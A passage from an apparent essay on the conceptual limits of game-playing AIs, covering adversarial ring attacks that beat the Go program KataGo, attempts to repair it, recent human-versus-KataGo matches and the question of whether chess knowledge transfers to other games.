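The most thoroughly studied failure of this kind is in Go. Players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are called its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it surrounds two separate empty points. Beginners learn this early because much of the game depends on which groups will live.

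Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, an open-source program that learned Go by a method much like AlphaZero's. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary lost to amateurs, but it won 97 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo much stronger than any human, and 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

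It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, and then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. This estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games, without a computer's help. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

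KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that the network miscounts the liberties of groups that form a ring. The network is convolutional, so it can only count a large group's liberties by passing running totals from each stone to its neighbours. This can give the correct total for a chain with two ends, but around a ring the count may return to where it started and include the same liberties again. The network might then count eight liberties for a ring that has four, and evaluate it as safe. Wu found that the misjudgement disappears if the ring is broken, even when the group inside remains surrounded. Large vulnerable rings probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so self-play did little to train the network to count their liberties correctly.

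If Wu is right, KataGo has a signal that matches whether a group is alive for nearly every shape but fails for rings. This is close to what Boge means by a proxy. Rings pose no special difficulty for people, since an amateur can count a ring's liberties in the same way as any other group's. KataGo's error also persists through an enormous search, so it isn't like a grandmaster's weaker play in an unfamiliar opening.

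The comparison is somewhat unfair to KataGo, because the adversary played a fixed version of it that couldn't learn from its defeats. Nobody has searched nearly as hard for a grandmaster's blind spots. But a person who loses to the trick can understand what happened and avoid rings in the next game. KataGo's developers and other researchers have tried to give it the same ability through further training.

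### Attempts at repair

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs. The first came from KataGo's developers, who since December 2022 had been starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. For the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can link distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers against each repaired program. The table gives the results with each program searching 65,536 positions per move. The researchers estimate that the transformer plays at a top human level with half that much search.

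| Repair | Games won by a new ring attack |
|---|---|
| Training from positions with rings | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A transformer | 78% |

The transformer's failure counts against Wu's explanation, or at least suggests that convolution isn't the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, which is also how AlphaZero learned chess. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to correct an error that both sides share.

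The repairs worked against attacks the programs had already faced. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers almost every time, but new attackers won with rings of a slightly different size or with different stones inside them. People find these differences subtle and the new attacks no harder to handle, whereas KataGo seems to need separate training for each. AlphaZero also learned one Penrose position without learning the next. We would expect these failures from a collection of narrow rules, and they are better evidence that a concept is missing than a loss of eight points in Chess960.

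More search helped in some cases. One new attacker won 81 per cent of its games against the program from the nine-round training when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when the program searched 4,096.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, and nobody appears to have published a similar test of a later one. Researchers still treat the problem as open. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites the attacks on KataGo as one reason to build programs that prove whether a group of stones can live. It also mentions ELF OpenGo, another AlphaZero-type program, which often mishandled ladders, zigzag chases that beginners learn to predict.

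The programs remain far ahead in ordinary play. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, but with a two-stone handicap in his favor. He won the deciding game by playing for territory and avoiding fights.

Shin lost the first game after KataGo played an odd second move. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes him as saying that this move, perhaps a one-point mistake, made a month of preparation "useless". So the best human player also did worse in an unfamiliar position. He won the next two games within days, although KataGo opened differently again in the last one.

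### From one game to another

A different game is the hardest test of whether AlphaZero's chess knowledge generalizes. DeepMind trained AlphaZero from scratch for each game, so the chess network never applied its knowledge to shogi or Go.

Mészáros and colleagues came closer to testing this with Horde, a chess variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. Without further training, their transformer made legal moves 96 per cent of the time. It also won 76 of its 250 games as Black against weakened engines, partly because it tended to capture pieces. But it finished last in the tournament, and its Lichess rating was higher than those of only 8 per cent of Horde players. Its human opponents could read the rules, but the model was given no information about the changed aim.

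A chess player who takes up shogi can bring ideas from chess and work out which need adjusting. In shogi, for instance, players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, so a piece in hand may have more squares available to it than any piece on the board. It is less clear how much ideas from chess help. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet concluded that familiarity with a problem area matters more than general strategies, and their players were only switching between chess openings.

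Researchers could test transfer in AlphaZero more directly by training a shogi network that starts from the middle blocks of the chess network, since convolutions work on a board of any size. If it learned shogi from fewer games than a network that started from random parameters, something useful would have carried over. A third shogi network, starting from the middle blocks of the Go network, would help to identify what carried over. Pieces don't move in Go, so if the network that started from chess needed far fewer games than the one that started from Go, the useful part would probably include knowledge of how pieces move and block one another.
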